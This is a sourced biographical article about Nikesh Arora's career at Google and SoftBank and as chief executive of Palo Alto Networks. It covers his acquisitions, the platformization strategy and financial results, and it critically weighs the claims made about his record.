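# Nikesh Arora: a professional biography, from Google and SoftBank to Palo Alto Networks

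## Education, finance, telecoms and Google, 1989 to 2014

Nikesh Arora is an Indian-born American executive who has been chairman and chief executive of Palo Alto Networks, a California cybersecurity company, since June 2018. The company began with firewalls, equipment or software that inspects the traffic entering and leaving a network and blocks what is not allowed. Much of its business now depends on AI. Frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, can find weaknesses in a company's systems very quickly. Companies must also control AI agents, systems that use software tools and access rights to carry out tasks by themselves. Garfinkle (2026), in *Palo Alto Networks' Nikesh Arora is building a defense*, described him as a counsellor to the heads of AI companies, including Sam Altman of OpenAI. Arora came to Palo Alto Networks without a background in security, having spent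 his first 25 working years in finance, telecoms and advertising.

### From Varanasi to Boston

Arora earned a bachelor's degree in electrical engineering in 1989 from the Institute of Technology of Banaras Hindu University in Varanasi, now IIT (BHU). He went there essentially because his best friend did, according to *Google's 4th ace*, a 2009 profile in the Indian magazine Business Today. After graduating, he spent a year in Delhi selling Wipro computers to the government, travelling by two-wheeler, before leaving for graduate school in Boston.

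Arora then earned two American degrees, an MBA from Northeastern University and a master's in finance from Boston College. Google's *Management team*, the company's official biographies as of January 2013, credits him with distinction in both. He has also held the CFA designation, a professional qualification for investment analysts, since 1999. The World Economic Forum's short biography, *Nikesh Arora*, wrongly lists the MBA as an MSc.

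Arora's account of arriving in America has varied a little over the years. In June 2026 he said on Harry Stebbings's podcast, which 许 published in Chinese translation as *一线厂商：超过一半的企业现在用AI的方法是错的*, that he had landed with two suitcases and $200. To pay his tuition, he worked as a security guard, took notes for disabled people and flipped burgers at Burger King, the same jobs he had listed in a 2005 interview with the London newspaper *The Independent*. Burrell's *Nikesh Arora* records that the Burger King job lasted two days and that he also taught corporate finance to adult students. McGibbon, who interviewed him for the trade paper *Press Gazette* when Arora was 38, wrote that he had arrived with two suitcases and a $3,000 loan from his father. Both versions could be true if most of the loan went on fees, but Arora is the only source for the $200.

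Arora joined Fidelity Investments, a Boston fund manager, in 1992. He started by writing code, he recalled in *Nikesh Arora on the Virtues of Being an Outsider*, a podcast from the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, and he moved up through finance and technology posts. He also held a management position at another Boston fund manager, Putnam Investments, though Google's biographies of him give no dates for it. The first job he says he loved was as a buy-side analyst, researching companies and recommending shares to his own firm's portfolio managers. By his account, the hard part came two weeks after a recommendation, when the company did something that did not fit his argument. Rather than change his mind every two weeks, he held to a long-term view and kept his doubts to himself. He told Sequoia Capital that he fell back on this habit years later as a new chief executive.

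### T-Motion and T-Mobile

In 1999 Arora left Boston for Europe and began working with Deutsche Telekom, the German telephone group. Burrell writes that he lived in a small flat in Bonn while working as a consultant, then moved to London, but Business Today reports that he went to London first and had his own advisory firm, with Deutsche Telekom as a client. This work led to T-Motion, which he founded in 1999 or 2000.

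T-Motion, a portal that gave subscribers a menu of services, was meant to sell the internet on mobile phones. Arora took the idea from Japan, where consumers had already embraced the technology. According to a 2001 press sheet still online at Hydrogen Ambassadors, a trade-fair site, the German network T-Mobil offered its customers banking and news through T-Motion using WAP, an early standard for reaching internet content on a phone. The same year, Deutsche Telekom showed a second T-Motion portal at a Berlin electronics fair. It offered information and clips from films and television on handheld organisers connected through a phone.

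"Founder" needs some qualification, because Arora started T-Motion inside a very large telephone group, with the group's subscribers as its market. T-Mobil called T-Motion a joint venture in its press sheet, while Google (2004) called it a subsidiary of T-Mobile International in the release announcing his appointment at Google.

As a board member of T-Mobile International, Arora admitted to RCR Wireless News, a trade paper, that there was "not a strong mobile data market today". He said that handsets were poor, applications did not work, billing was disconnected from the phones and content was delivered badly. T-Mobile International absorbed T-Motion in 2002, according to the Asia Society's short biography, *Nikesh Arora*.

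As chief marketing officer, Arora was then responsible for several of the things he had complained about. Google's release lists his responsibilities as all product development, terminals (the phones themselves), brand and marketing for T-Mobile Europe. Other biographies say he held the title at T-Mobile International, the parent company, and disagree on whether he started in 2001 or 2002. When the company named his successor, it said he had left in September "at his own request", according to RCR Wireless News' *T-Mobile International names new CMO*. Google's announcement that November shows that the year was 2004. Business Today credits him with making T-Mobile the dominant carrier in Europe, but it gives no figures, so the claim is better treated as praise.

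### Google in Europe

Arora was about to set up another mobile services company when a friend told him about an opening at Google. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, interviewed him on a walk around the British Museum. They talked much of the time about the Rosetta Stone and how it resembled Google's work translating its services. Business Today reported that Google chose him over 25 others. Arora has since said that he took a pay cut and did not know how advertising was sold.

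Google named Arora vice president of European operations on 22 November 2004, a new post based in London, and he started in December. In its announcement, Google credited him with 16 years of management experience, which would date from 1988, a year before he graduated. He reported to Omid Kordestani, who had run Google's sales since 1999. Google made its money from advertisements and charged advertisers only when somebody clicked. Arora was responsible for signing partners and for hiring and training the people who sold those advertisements across nine offices from Stockholm to Madrid. He has said that he changed nothing for the first three months.

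Arora also had to defend Google in public. French commentators accused the company of "cultural imperialism", and he replied in the 2005 interview that Google.fr was a French site whose searches returned French content, on a technology platform that happened to come from California. He added that about 60 per cent of French consumers used it, so they were "voting with their fingers". His reply addressed the language of the results but not the worry that one foreign company was deciding their order, which a 60 per cent share could only deepen. In the same interview he defended Google's plan to scan 15 million library books, arguing that people who found unfamiliar works online would go on to buy them.

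Arora also took charge of the Middle East and Africa in 2007. Business Today reports that revenue for the whole region grew from under $1 billion to $8 billion in four years, while Google entered more than 15 new countries there and increased its staff from 1,000 to 3,000. The starting figure for staff looks high, because Google had about 3,500 employees worldwide in mid-2005. The company would not tell Burrell how many of them were in Europe.

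### Chief business officer

In April 2009 Kordestani became an adviser to the chief executive and the founders, and Arora took over from him as president of global sales operations and business development. Google's statement, which Rediff carried, gave Arora's previous title as president of international operations, although most biographies give it as president for Europe, the Middle East and Africa. Only Page and Brin also held the rank of president. Arora became chief business officer in 2011, according to International Business Times' *Google's Chief Business Officer Nikesh Arora Quits to Join SoftBank*. Some later articles date that title to 2009, when he was doing much the same work under a different title.

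The job covered all of Google's revenue and customer operations, marketing and partnerships. Under him the company also moved into display advertising (pictures and video rather than the text advertisements beside search results), mainly on YouTube. Arora told Sequoia Capital that marketing had not come under the head of sales before him, and it did not stay there after him. He oversaw marketing for about five years, which is probably why he told Stebbings that he had been Google's chief marketing officer for five years. He does not have that title in any of the company's own documents.

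Arora had no authority over the products. He tells a story, as a compliment of sorts, in which Page, who became chief executive in 2011, told him that no technology company had ever failed because of sales. Page said he could show Arora how to do the job better if he had two spare hours, but he needed the time for products.

The largest deal Arora worked on was Google's purchase of the phone maker Motorola Mobility in 2011. Google was worried about its Android operating system for phones, and rivals including Apple and Microsoft had just paid $4.5 billion for the patents of Nortel, a telecoms equipment maker. Next TV's *Google Originally Wanted To Buy Only Motorola Mobility's Patents*, citing a regulatory filing, reports that Google first asked for part of the patent portfolio. Motorola's chief executive, Sanjay Jha, replied that selling a large part of it could be a problem for his company,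 and the talks turned to buying the whole company. At the start of August, Google offered $30 a share, when the shares were trading at about $22. Motorola refused, and the two sides settled at $40, or $12.5 billion in all. Andy Rubin, the head of Android, had made the first approach, and Page and Arora joined the negotiations later.

Arora's reported pay at Google for 2009 was $26.3 million, but Rediff (2010) noted that only $3.7 million of it was salary and cash bonus. Most of the rest was share awards, which American disclosure rules count at their value on the day they are granted, regardless of what they are later worth. By 2014 he was Google's highest-paid executive.

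### How much of the growth was his

Google's revenue grew from about $3.2 billion in 2004, the year Arora arrived, to just under $60 billion, including Motorola's sales, in 2013, his last full year. Admirers have linked this growth to Arora. Hackett (2018) wrote in *What to Expect of Google and Softbank Star Nikesh Arora* that he helped turn a quirky start-up into a disciplined commercial force, and quoted Eric Schmidt, Google's chief executive until 2011, calling him "the finest analytical businessman I have ever worked with".

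Much of the growth was under way before Arora joined. Helft (2014), in *An early Googler returns to the fold (officially)*, credits Kordestani for the period, ending in 2009, in which Google became the world's largest seller of advertising. Arora told Burrell that revenue had risen 80 per cent in the previous year, but he had worked at Google for only about one month of that year.

Arora's record in Europe is the better test because the region's growth can be compared with the rest of Google's. Europe brought in a little over 20 per cent of revenue when he took it on. The Deccan Herald reported Google's 2009 revenue as $23.65 billion, so a region that had kept a fifth of the total would have earned about $4.7 billion. Business Today put the region's revenue at $8 billion, roughly $3 billion a year more than Google's general expansion would explain. Arora's hiring and local partnerships are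 a plausible cause of some of that gain, and so is Google's later arrival in Europe, where it had more room to grow. Schmidt praised Arora at the time for bringing order to the sales organisation and understanding that different countries needed different strategies.

Arora told Sequoia Capital that by the time he left Google, Europe was its largest business, bigger than the United States. The 2009 figures do not support this. Europe's $8 billion was about a third of Google's revenue that year, and Business Today put the United States and Europe together at over 80 per cent, which leaves the United States with well over 40 per cent.

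No such comparison exists for the global job, because Arora was in charge of selling all of Google's products everywhere and nobody else was doing the same work. Google's products were in enormous demand, and by most accounts he ran sales competently. Revenue grew about two and a half times between 2009 and 2013, but the totals do not show how much of that growth came from his work and how much from the engineers'.

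### Reputation and resignation

At Google, Arora gained a reputation for what Garfinkle (2026), in *Why Sam Altman takes his hardest questions to Nikesh Arora*, calls "tear-inducing toughness". He does not deny it. He told her that people who come to a meeting unprepared will leave knowing they were unprepared, and that anyone with too much to do should hand him the work rather than turn up "looking dazed". He argues that nobody would excuse an engineer who skipped the checks on an aircraft carrying 200 people, so he should not excuse his own staff. The comparison has some force for a company that protects hospitals and banks, where he was working when he made it, but much less for an advertising sales team, where he gained the reputation.

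After Arora resigned, a former employee told Business Insider that Kordestani was "nowhere near the hard-nosed strategist that Nikesh is" but was incredibly nice and popular. Another former employee greeted the news on Twitter with "Omid's back!!!" Two former employees are weak evidence of the mood at a company with tens of thousands of staff, though Arora's own account is consistent with theirs.

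Google announced Arora's departure on 17 July 2014, with its second-quarter results. He was leaving to run a new internet and media arm of SoftBank, as Business Insider's *Google's Chief Business Officer Is Leaving The Company* reported. Several senior people had changed jobs or left in the preceding months, including Vic Gundotra, who ran Google's social network. Fortune (2014) reported that Patrick Pichette, the finance chief, thanked Arora on the investor call for nearly a decade of work and declined to discuss the change in detail. Page gave Arora's job to Kordestani "for now", and the appointment was official by October.

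## SoftBank and the planned succession, 2014 to 2018

In 2014 SoftBank was a Japanese telecoms group that controlled the American mobile network Sprint and held a stake worth more than $50 billion in Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company. Its founder and chief executive, Masayoshi Son, hired Arora to help him plan the group's global growth and to oversee its internet, telecoms, media and investment activities.

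### From vice chairman to likely successor

Arora joined SoftBank in September 2014 as vice chairman and as chief executive of a new subsidiary, SoftBank Internet and Media. SoftBank had announced an October start but gave September in later releases. In Griffith's *Nikesh Arora Interview* (2016), Arora recalled that when he joined, he and Son had discussed the succession as a possibility, without guarantees.

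On 11 May 2015 Son announced "SoftBank 2.0", a plan to turn a Japanese business with foreign assets into a global one that relied less on its founder. As part of the plan, SoftBank made Arora president and chief operating officer from 19 June (SoftBank, 2015). He also became a representative director, which in Japan means a director who can act for the company in transactions. Ken Miyauchi, who had joined SoftBank in 1984, gave up the same title to concentrate on the Japanese phone business, according to SoftBank's *Change of Representative Director and Appointments of Directors* (2015).

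Son told reporters that Arora was a "strong candidate" to succeed him, saying Arora was ten years younger and more able. He added, "I'm not going to retire soon", Reuters reported. That August he said he expected Arora to succeed him "at the appropriate time". Son did not give a date on either occasion, and the plan later failed over when the succession would happen.

### The investments

Arora began with India. He had wanted three months off between Google and SoftBank but got only one, during which Son called and said they should go to India. Quartz's *Overpaid and underperforming* reported that by April 2016 SoftBank had put more than $2 billion into Indian start-ups, most of them chosen after Arora arrived. They included the online marketplace Snapdeal, the hotel-booking company Oyo and the property site Housing.com. Firstpost's *SoftBank's domestic telecom chief Ken Miyauchi replaces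 Nikesh Arora as President, COO* puts the 2014 investment in the ride-hailing company Ola at $210 million.

The largest single commitment of known size was $1 billion for Coupang, a South Korean online retailer. Arora announced it within days of becoming Son's likely successor, according to NDTV. SoftBank also bought a $250 million stake in GrabTaxi, a South-East Asian ride-hailing company, and a $100 million stake in Banjo, an American data company, according to Business Standard's *Arora betting big*. It led a $1 billion funding round for the American online lender SoFi, with other investors supplying part of the money. Arora's first purchase, in October 2014, was DramaFever, a video site for foreign television. Streaming Media's *SoftBank Group to Acquire Premium Online Video Leader DramaFever* (2014) describes it as the largest of its kind.

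It is hard to say how far these were Arora's decisions. Business Standard's *Arora's 2-yr tenure costs SoftBank $300 million* credits him with leading the investments in Snapdeal, Ola, Housing.com and Oyo. But Arora told Griffith that Son was involved in every part of a deal, including how the terms were structured. The two largest purchases of the period were plainly Son's decisions. He bought Sprint before Arora came and agreed to buy the British chip designer ARM for $32 billion just after Arora left.

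Some of the investments failed quickly. SoftBank had sold DramaFever by April 2016, and Arora conceded that Housing.com had not done well. That July, Son defended the rest by saying that outside investors had valued the companies more highly in later funding rounds, which he called an "extremely high return". A month earlier, Arora had told Griffith that an investor makes money only by selling a company or taking it public. By that stricter test, the gains were still on paper, and many of those in India did not last. In May 2017 SoftBank announced a loss of $1.4 billion on investments, largely in Indian start-ups, according to the opening of a Wall Street Journal article that one of the newspaper's reporters posted as *New Story* (2017).

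Coupang did much better. In 2024, Semafor counted it among the start-ups that had succeeded because of SoftBank's money. The article was about the Vision Fund, a $100 billion fund that SoftBank set up after Arora left, so he can take credit for an early bet on Coupang but not for all the money invested in it.

### Selling Alibaba shares and Supercell

Arora's influence is easier to see in what SoftBank sold. Alok Sama, a former Morgan Stanley banker whom Arora recruited, asked Son in 2014 whether he was considering selling Alibaba shares. In *How Softbank's Masayoshi Son charmed a veteran Morgan Stanley banker*, Sama (2024) recalls that Son replied, "I will never sell Alibaba," and called anyone who thought he should stupid. Son had already held on too long to SoftBank's stake in Yahoo. By Arora's account, it was once worth $55 billion, and Son eventually sold it for about $2 billion. Sama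 puts the peak lower, at a little over $30 billion.

In June 2016 SoftBank said it would sell up to $10 billion of its Alibaba shares. On 21 June it agreed to sell its stake in Supercell, the Finnish maker of the game *Clash of Clans*, to the Chinese company Tencent for $8.6 billion. It also sold shares in GungHo, a Japanese games company. Arora said the Alibaba sale had taken nine months to arrange and the Supercell sale six to nine months. He put the cash raised at $18 billion.

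Son said that Arora had been "in command" of the Alibaba and Supercell sales. Son was defending Arora's pay and had a reason to be generous, but his change of mind about Alibaba supports the claim. SoftBank had presented the sales as a way to reduce its debts, which exceeded $100 billion, but within weeks Son was using the proceeds to help pay for ARM.

### Pay and the share purchase

SoftBank paid Arora 16.6 billion yen (about $135 million) for the seven months to March 2015, a Japanese record that included a signing bonus. The following year he received 8.04 billion yen ($73 million), while Son received 130 million yen ($1.2 million), according to BloombergQuint's *SoftBank President Arora Receives Pay Package of $73 Million*. Arora's resignation cost SoftBank another 6.8 billion yen, which brought his total from $208 million to about $300 million.

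In August 2015 SoftBank announced in *Purchase of Shares by SBG's Representative Director and President & COO* that Arora would personally buy about 60 billion yen ($483 million) of its shares on the open market over six months. Arora, who borrowed to pay for the shares, called the purchase "an enormous risk". At that week's price of 7,477 yen a share, the money would have bought about 0.69 per cent of SoftBank, according to Business Recorder, and made him its largest individual shareholder after Son.

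Arora owned the shares for less than a year. When he resigned, he sold them to Son at what *Nikesh Arora Resigns at SoftBank* (Griffith, 2016) called a "significant loss". Four days later, Arora told Griffith that the loss was "very small". Neither he nor Son disclosed the price. If Arora had paid 7,477 yen for every share and sold at 5,994 yen, the closing price on the day he left the board, he would have lost about a fifth of his money, or 12 billion yen. But he bought the shares over six months and may have paid much less on average. Business Standard reports that SoftBank also bought back 10.7 billion yen of shares from him, but does not specify whether these were among the shares he had pledged to buy.

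### The shareholder letters

On 20 January 2016 the American law firm Boies Schiller & Flexner sent SoftBank an 11-page letter on behalf of unnamed shareholders. They wanted an investigation of Arora within 60 days and threatened legal action. They did not disclose how many shares they held.

The shareholders objected to Arora's work as a senior adviser to Silver Lake, an American private equity firm that also owned Alibaba shares. They compared his investment strategy to throwing darts at a board, citing Housing.com and a further investment in Snapdeal, whose chief executive had recently said the company had enough money for years. They also called his pay "alarming and intolerable".

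When the letter became public in April, Son said he had "1,000% confidence" in Arora. SoftBank said it knew about the Silver Lake post and was comfortable with it. Arora said the post took 10 to 20 hours a year. He had earlier explained that he told his contact at the firm whenever he had a conflict, which left him to judge his own conflicts.

In *SoftBank Shareholder Criticizes President Nikesh Arora*, Griffith (2016) thought the allegations "flimsy" because Son was an erratic dealmaker himself and because such investments take years to pay off. Her second reason is better, since Son's mistakes do not excuse Arora's. The complaint about pay was harder to answer, because SoftBank had paid Arora a record sum before anyone could know whether his investments would succeed.

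SoftBank had set up a committee of independent board members in February, advised by two outside law firms. On 20 June SoftBank (2016) announced that the committee had found the claims about Arora's conduct to be "without merit". The short statement gave no reasons, so outsiders could not tell how the committee had dealt with each complaint. Quartz wrote in *SoftBank says an internal investigation found COO Nikesh Arora has done nothing wrong* that Arora now seemed in little danger of losing his place as heir apparent, but he resigned the day after SoftBank's announcement.

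### The resignation

SoftBank gave two slightly different accounts of Arora's resignation on 21 June 2016. In the main announcement (SoftBank, 2016), Son described a change of mind. He had hoped to hand over to Arora on his own 60th birthday, in 2017, but now wanted to stay for "at least another five to ten years", develop Sprint and work on "a few more crazy ideas". In the formal notice, *Change of Representative Director (Resignation)* (2016), SoftBank instead described two people who had never agreed on a date. Son had intended to keep leading for the time being, while Arora wanted to start taking over within a few years.

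Arora's account supports the first version. He told Griffith that about six weeks earlier, he and Son were preparing for the annual shareholder meeting when they came to a slide that showed Son still in charge in his sixties. Arora asked Son whether he was ready. "Ready for what?" Son said. Arora reminded him of his promise to make Arora chief executive when Son turned 60, and Son admitted that he had not thought about it very hard. After several phone calls, Son decided to stay on for another five to ten years. Arora said he might have stayed if Son had not already told people that Arora would take over soon.

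Son told shareholders on 22 June that Arora was a "victim" of Son's wish to keep power a little longer, according to *SoftBank's founder reverses retirement plans, says heir apparent 'victim'* (2016), a report from the news agency AFP. Miyauchi replaced Arora as president the same day. There were probably other difficulties besides the timing. The Wall Street Journal later reported that Son and Arora had begun to disagree about investments, and Arora said that part of his job had been to temper Son's enthusiasm.

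On 30 June, after Arora had resigned, Bloomberg reported that the US Securities and Exchange Commission was examining whether he had had conflicts of interest at SoftBank. Fortune's *The SEC Is Reportedly Investigating SoftBank Ex-President Nikesh Arora* (2016) adds that a SoftBank spokesman responded by citing the committee's finding. No charge or clearance has come to light.

### The alleged campaign against him

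In March 2017 an Indian financial regulator received a complaint alleging that current or former SoftBank executives had taken kickbacks on the Indian investments. SoftBank denied the allegation and blamed a "malicious smear campaign". According to TechStory (2017), its spokesman said that Nicolas Giannakopoulos, a Swiss consultant who claimed to be a shareholder, appeared to be fronting the campaign. A year earlier, Griffith had named him as the leader of the shareholders behind the January letter.

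In February 2020, The Wall Street Journal alleged that Rajeev Misra, a former banker who had joined SoftBank soon after Arora and later ran the Vision Fund, had organised a campaign to remove Arora and Sama. The newspaper relied on emails, other records and people familiar with the matter, according to Varnham O'Regan (2020) in *Negative leaks and a 'honey trap'*.

Inc42's *Sex, Power, Money* gives more detail on the allegations. Misra reportedly paid $500,000 to a company belonging to Alessandro Benedetti, an Italian businessman. Benedetti allegedly hired private investigators, recruited Giannakopoulos and sent a team to Tokyo that tried and failed to lure Arora into a hotel room fitted with cameras. Giannakopoulos allegedly gave journalists screenshots of Arora's and Sama's private bank records. The Journal also reported that Benedetti had taken the shareholder complaint to Boies Schiller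 after another law firm declined it, and had arranged for Giannakopoulos to be the nominal shareholder.

Misra's spokesman said he "did not orchestrate a campaign against his former colleagues" and that the payment was for an investment in the oil industry. Neither Inc42 nor Varnham O'Regan records a reply from Benedetti or Giannakopoulos. SoftBank said it had spent years trying to find out who was behind a "campaign of falsehoods" and would review the newspaper's findings. It had earlier asked Shearman & Sterling, one of the law firms that advised the board committee, to look for a link between Benedetti and somebody inside SoftBank, but dropped that inquiry in 2019 without a substantial result. In May 2020 The Japan Times (2020) reported that SoftBank had acknowledged an internal review amid allegations that Misra had tried to damage rivals. SoftBank has not made the review's outcome public.

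Nobody has established that Misra directed a campaign, or that a campaign drove Arora out. The Journal reported that Misra was planning to leave in mid-2016, before Arora resigned, which is hard to reconcile with a plot to rise in Arora's place. The origin of the shareholder letters also does not settle whether their criticisms were fair. Housing.com had done badly, and the pay figures came from SoftBank.

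### Between companies

Arora became an adviser to SoftBank on 1 July 2016. He expected to spend a year in the role, helping the companies SoftBank had invested in and the people he had hired. He told Griffith that he would take some time off and had "no idea" what kind of company he might run next. When she asked whether he would run Yahoo for a private equity owner, he laughed and said no seven times. He had previously turned down the top jobs at Yahoo and Skype because he could not see how to fix either company.

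Arora wrote on Twitter that he left SoftBank because he "didn't want to be CEO in waiting past my sell by date". He seems to have wanted to run a company himself rather than keep waiting to lead SoftBank. He was 50 when Palo Alto Networks made him chief executive in June 2018.

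## Palo Alto Networks and the move into cloud security, 2018 to 2024

Nir Zuk, an engineer who had worked for the security companies Check Point and NetScreen, co-founded Palo Alto Networks in 2005. In the fiscal year that ended in July 2018, the company had about 54,000 customers and revenue of $2.27 billion, up 29 per cent, according to its proxy statement that autumn. Firewalls and other products brought in 38 per cent of revenue in the last full quarter before Arora arrived. The rest came from subscriptions and support, but many of the subscriptions were add-ons to a firewall.

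### An outsider as chief executive

Arora replaced Mark McLaughlin, who had run the company for nearly seven years and stayed on as vice chairman. Murray (2018) reported in *Nikesh Arora to Become CEO of Palo Alto Networks* that McLaughlin wanted more time with his family. The company was not hiring Arora to rescue it, as its share price had risen 90 per cent in a year, though Hackett noted that its losses had also grown.

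The board wanted someone who had managed a much larger business and could form partnerships with the big cloud companies. It credited Arora with taking Google's search business from $2 billion in revenue to over $60 billion. That overstated his role, since Google's revenue had already passed $2 billion when he joined. His lack of security experience mattered less because Zuk stayed as chief technology officer and Lee Klarich, who had managed the company's products since 2006, stayed as chief product officer. In November 2018 another Google executive, Amit Singh, joined as president.

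Arora's salary and target bonus were $1 million each, but nearly all of his package was in shares. He would receive about $40 million in shares over seven years. If he also bought $20 million of shares with his own money within 30 days, the company would match the purchase over four years, provided he kept every share. In *Palo Alto Networks' New CEO Is Betting $20 Million* (Hackett, 2018), Asheem Chandna, a director, said the board wanted Arora to have "strong skin in the game".

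The last part was an option to buy 1,158,100 shares at $198.50 each. A quarter of the options depended on the share price rising by just over half within four years, and only the last quarter depended on it tripling, within seven. These terms were easier than those described by Hackett, who wrote that Arora would get the options only if he tripled the company's market value, and by The Japan Times (2018), which reported that about half the package depended on the shares more than doubling.

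### Why a firewall was not enough

A firewall at the edge of an office network can inspect only the traffic that passes through it. By 2018 companies were moving their software to computers rented from Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Employees at home could reach that software over the internet without going through the office network. Programmers could start a new server in minutes, and if they left its files open to the public, a thief could copy the files without any traffic passing through the company's firewall.

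Palo Alto Networks already sold a software firewall that could inspect traffic in the cloud but could not find every badly chosen setting. Programmers had also begun to package software in containers, which bundle a program with everything it needs to run, or to write "serverless" functions, which the cloud provider runs only when called. Cloud security, the protection of software and data on rented computers, therefore required different tools.

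McLaughlin had started buying security companies. Earlier in 2018, Palo Alto Networks paid $300 million for Evident.io, a cloud security firm, and $100 million for Secdo, an Israeli company that protected laptops and other devices, according to SiliconANGLE's *Palo Alto Networks inks $173M deal to acquire cloud security startup RedLock* (2018). Arora continued the acquisitions on a much larger scale.

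### The purchases

Between October 2018 and March 2021, Palo Alto Networks completed eleven acquisitions for about $2.9 billion. The prices below come from its annual report (Palo Alto Networks, 2021).

| Company | Completed | Price ($m) | What it does | Where it went |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RedLock | October 2018 | 158 | Detects threats across public clouds | Prisma Cloud |
| Demisto | March 2019 | 474 | Automates the response to attacks | Cortex |
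| PureSec | June 2019 | 37 | Protects serverless functions | Prisma Cloud |
| Twistlock | July 2019 | 378 | Protects containers | Prisma Cloud |
| Zingbox | September 2019 | 66 | Protects connected devices | Firewalls and Cortex |
| Aporeto | December 2019 | 144 | Controls which programs may communicate | Prisma Cloud |
| CloudGenix | April 2020 | 403 | Connects branch offices | Prisma remote access |
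| Crypsis | September 2020 | 228 | Investigates break-ins for clients | Consulting |
| Sinefa | November 2020 | 27 | Monitors how well applications work for users | Prisma remote access |
| Expanse | December 2020 | 797 | Finds systems exposed to the internet | Cortex |
| Bridgecrew | March 2021 | 157 | Checks cloud software during development | Prisma Cloud |

Some of these prices are lower than those announced at the time, which were about $560 million for Demisto and $410 million for Twistlock. Much of the difference is share awards that employees of the purchased company earn only if they stay, which accountants treat as future wages. Demisto's awards were worth $105 million, of which less than $10 million counted towards the price.

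The cloud security companies each covered a different stage or type of software. Bridgecrew's tool finds mistakes before a program goes live, RedLock's monitors the cloud accounts where it runs, and Twistlock's protects the containers. A customer who bought them separately would have had to match up the warnings from each. When Arora announced the Twistlock and PureSec deals, his stated aim, according to Palo Alto Networks' release, was to provide "the industry's most complete cloud security offering".

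Demisto made software for responding to security warnings. A security team wrote a "playbook", a list of steps for a given type of incident, and the software carried it out by sending commands to other security tools (SiliconANGLE, 2019). If a laptop showed signs of infection, for example, a playbook could disconnect it and open a case for an investigator. Demisto had more than 150 large customers, including several dozen in the Fortune 500, and SiliconANGLE attributed much of the acquisition price to them.

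Expanse, the largest of the eleven purchases, scans the internet for systems that belong to the customer and lists the ones an attacker could reach, including any the customer has forgotten. It can also check suppliers, or a company the customer is thinking of buying.

In late 2023 Palo Alto Networks also agreed to buy Dig Security, which finds and protects sensitive data in the cloud, and Talon, which makes a secure web browser for work. The browser lets companies protect their data when employees use their own computers. Tech Monitor put Talon's price at $625 million.

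### Prisma and Cortex

By mid-2019 Palo Alto Networks was selling its newer products under two names, Prisma and Cortex. Prisma covered cloud security and secure connections for remote workers and branch offices. Cortex was for security operations centres, the teams that watch for attacks and respond to them. Most of the purchased brands disappeared quickly. The company assigned RedLock's name and trademarks a useful life of six months when it valued them.

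Palo Alto Networks took longer to integrate the products than to rebrand them. It kept selling Twistlock separately while engineers built it into Prisma, and Demisto kept its connections to other vendors' tools. By 2021, RedLock, Twistlock, PureSec and Aporeto were all part of Prisma Cloud, and Demisto had become Cortex XSOAR. A shared brand does not prove that products work well together, and the company was not a neutral judge when it called Prisma Cloud the industry's most comprehensive product of its kind.

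Much of the value of the companies Palo Alto Networks bought depended on combining them. It spent $1.2 billion on four companies in fiscal 2021, and about three-quarters of that was goodwill, the part of the price above the value of identifiable assets such as technology and customer relationships. It attributed the goodwill mainly to the employees it gained and the benefits it expected from integration. It recorded no write-down of goodwill that year, so it still expected those benefits.

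Later sales suggest that the cloud purchases were worth making. By July 2023 Prisma Cloud had more than $500 million in annual recurring revenue, according to Palo Alto Networks' *Proxy Statement* for that year. The five cloud security companies in the table had cost about $870 million. The company's large sales force and its research and development, on which it spent more than $1.6 billion in fiscal 2023 alone, also contributed. The growth was also expensive. Palo Alto Networks lost roughly $500 million in fiscal 2021, although its operations brought in $1.5 billion of cash.

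### Platformization

Large companies have usually bought point products, security tools that do one job each, from many vendors. Arora wanted them to replace these tools with connected products from Palo Alto Networks, a strategy he called platformization. Customers would have fewer suppliers and could check for warnings in one place. Palo Alto Networks would sell more to each customer, who would then find it harder to leave.

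Customers' existing contracts made switching harder because they ended at different times, and a company that switched early had to pay two vendors for the same job. On 20 February 2024 Arora announced that Palo Alto Networks would speed up platformization. It would use introductory offers and deferred payments to win these customers, as described in Constellation Research's *Palo Alto Networks launches platform deals as it aims for cybersecurity share* (2024).

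Suppose a bank pays a rival $1 million a year for a cloud security tool, under a contract with a year left. Palo Alto Networks could try to sell the bank a three-year subscription now, with all $3 million due in advance. The sale would add $3 million to this year's billings, which are roughly the amounts a company invoices, including for services it has yet to provide. But the bank would be paying for both tools for a year and might refuse.

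Under the new offer, the bank uses the Palo Alto Networks tool free until the rival's contract ends, then pays $1 million a year for three years. Billings from the bank are zero in the first year and $1 million in each of the next three. Palo Alto Networks still collects $3 million, but later, and its recurring revenue rises by $1 million when the paid subscription begins. If the bank stays with the rival, Palo Alto Networks has provided a year of service for nothing.

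The company lowered its fiscal 2024 forecasts to match, cutting expected billings from $10.7–10.8 billion to $10.1–10.2 billion and expected revenue by about $200 million, to just under $8 billion. The shares fell just over 20 per cent in late trading, according to SiliconANGLE's *Palo Alto Networks’ strong quarterly performance overshadowed by outlook concerns* (2024), and closed the next day about 28 per cent down. The quarter's revenue and adjusted earnings had both beaten analysts' expectations, so investors were reacting to the forecast.

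They had reason to be suspicious. A company with weakening sales also gives discounts and lowers its forecasts, and for the first few quarters its figures would look much like those of a company carrying out Arora's plan. Specialist competitors could also argue that a free tool is a bad bargain if it misses attacks that theirs would catch. Arora needed customers to start paying when the free periods ended.

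### Buying customers from IBM

In 2024, Palo Alto Networks bought the cloud version of QRadar from IBM, which gave it another way to win customers from rival products. QRadar collects activity records from a company's systems and searches them for signs of an attack. Palo Alto Networks had a competing product, Cortex XSIAM, which combined this function with several other security tools and had brought in more than $200 million of orders in its first year.

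Palo Alto Networks now owned QRadar and wanted the product's users to move to XSIAM. It offered eligible customers free migration, with help from IBM's consultants. Customers who liked QRadar had less to gain from a move they had not asked for.

### Results through fiscal 2025

Arora asked investors to watch next-generation security annual recurring revenue (NGS ARR), the yearly value of subscriptions to the company's newer products, including Prisma, Cortex and some cloud-based services for firewalls.

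| Fiscal year to July | Revenue | Growth | NGS ARR | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $6.89bn | 25% | $2.95bn | 56% |
| 2024 | $8.03bn | 16% | $4.22bn | 43% |
| 2025 | $9.22bn | 15% | $5.6bn | 32% |

As in the example, growth in billings slowed, from 23 per cent in fiscal 2023 to 11 per cent in fiscal 2024, when billings reached $10.2 billion (Market Inference, 2024). The company added more NGS ARR each year: about $1.1 billion in fiscal 2023, $1.3 billion in 2024 and $1.4 billion in 2025. Its 2025 results also beat the top of its forecasts from a year earlier, which were $9.15 billion in revenue and $5.47 billion in NGS ARR.

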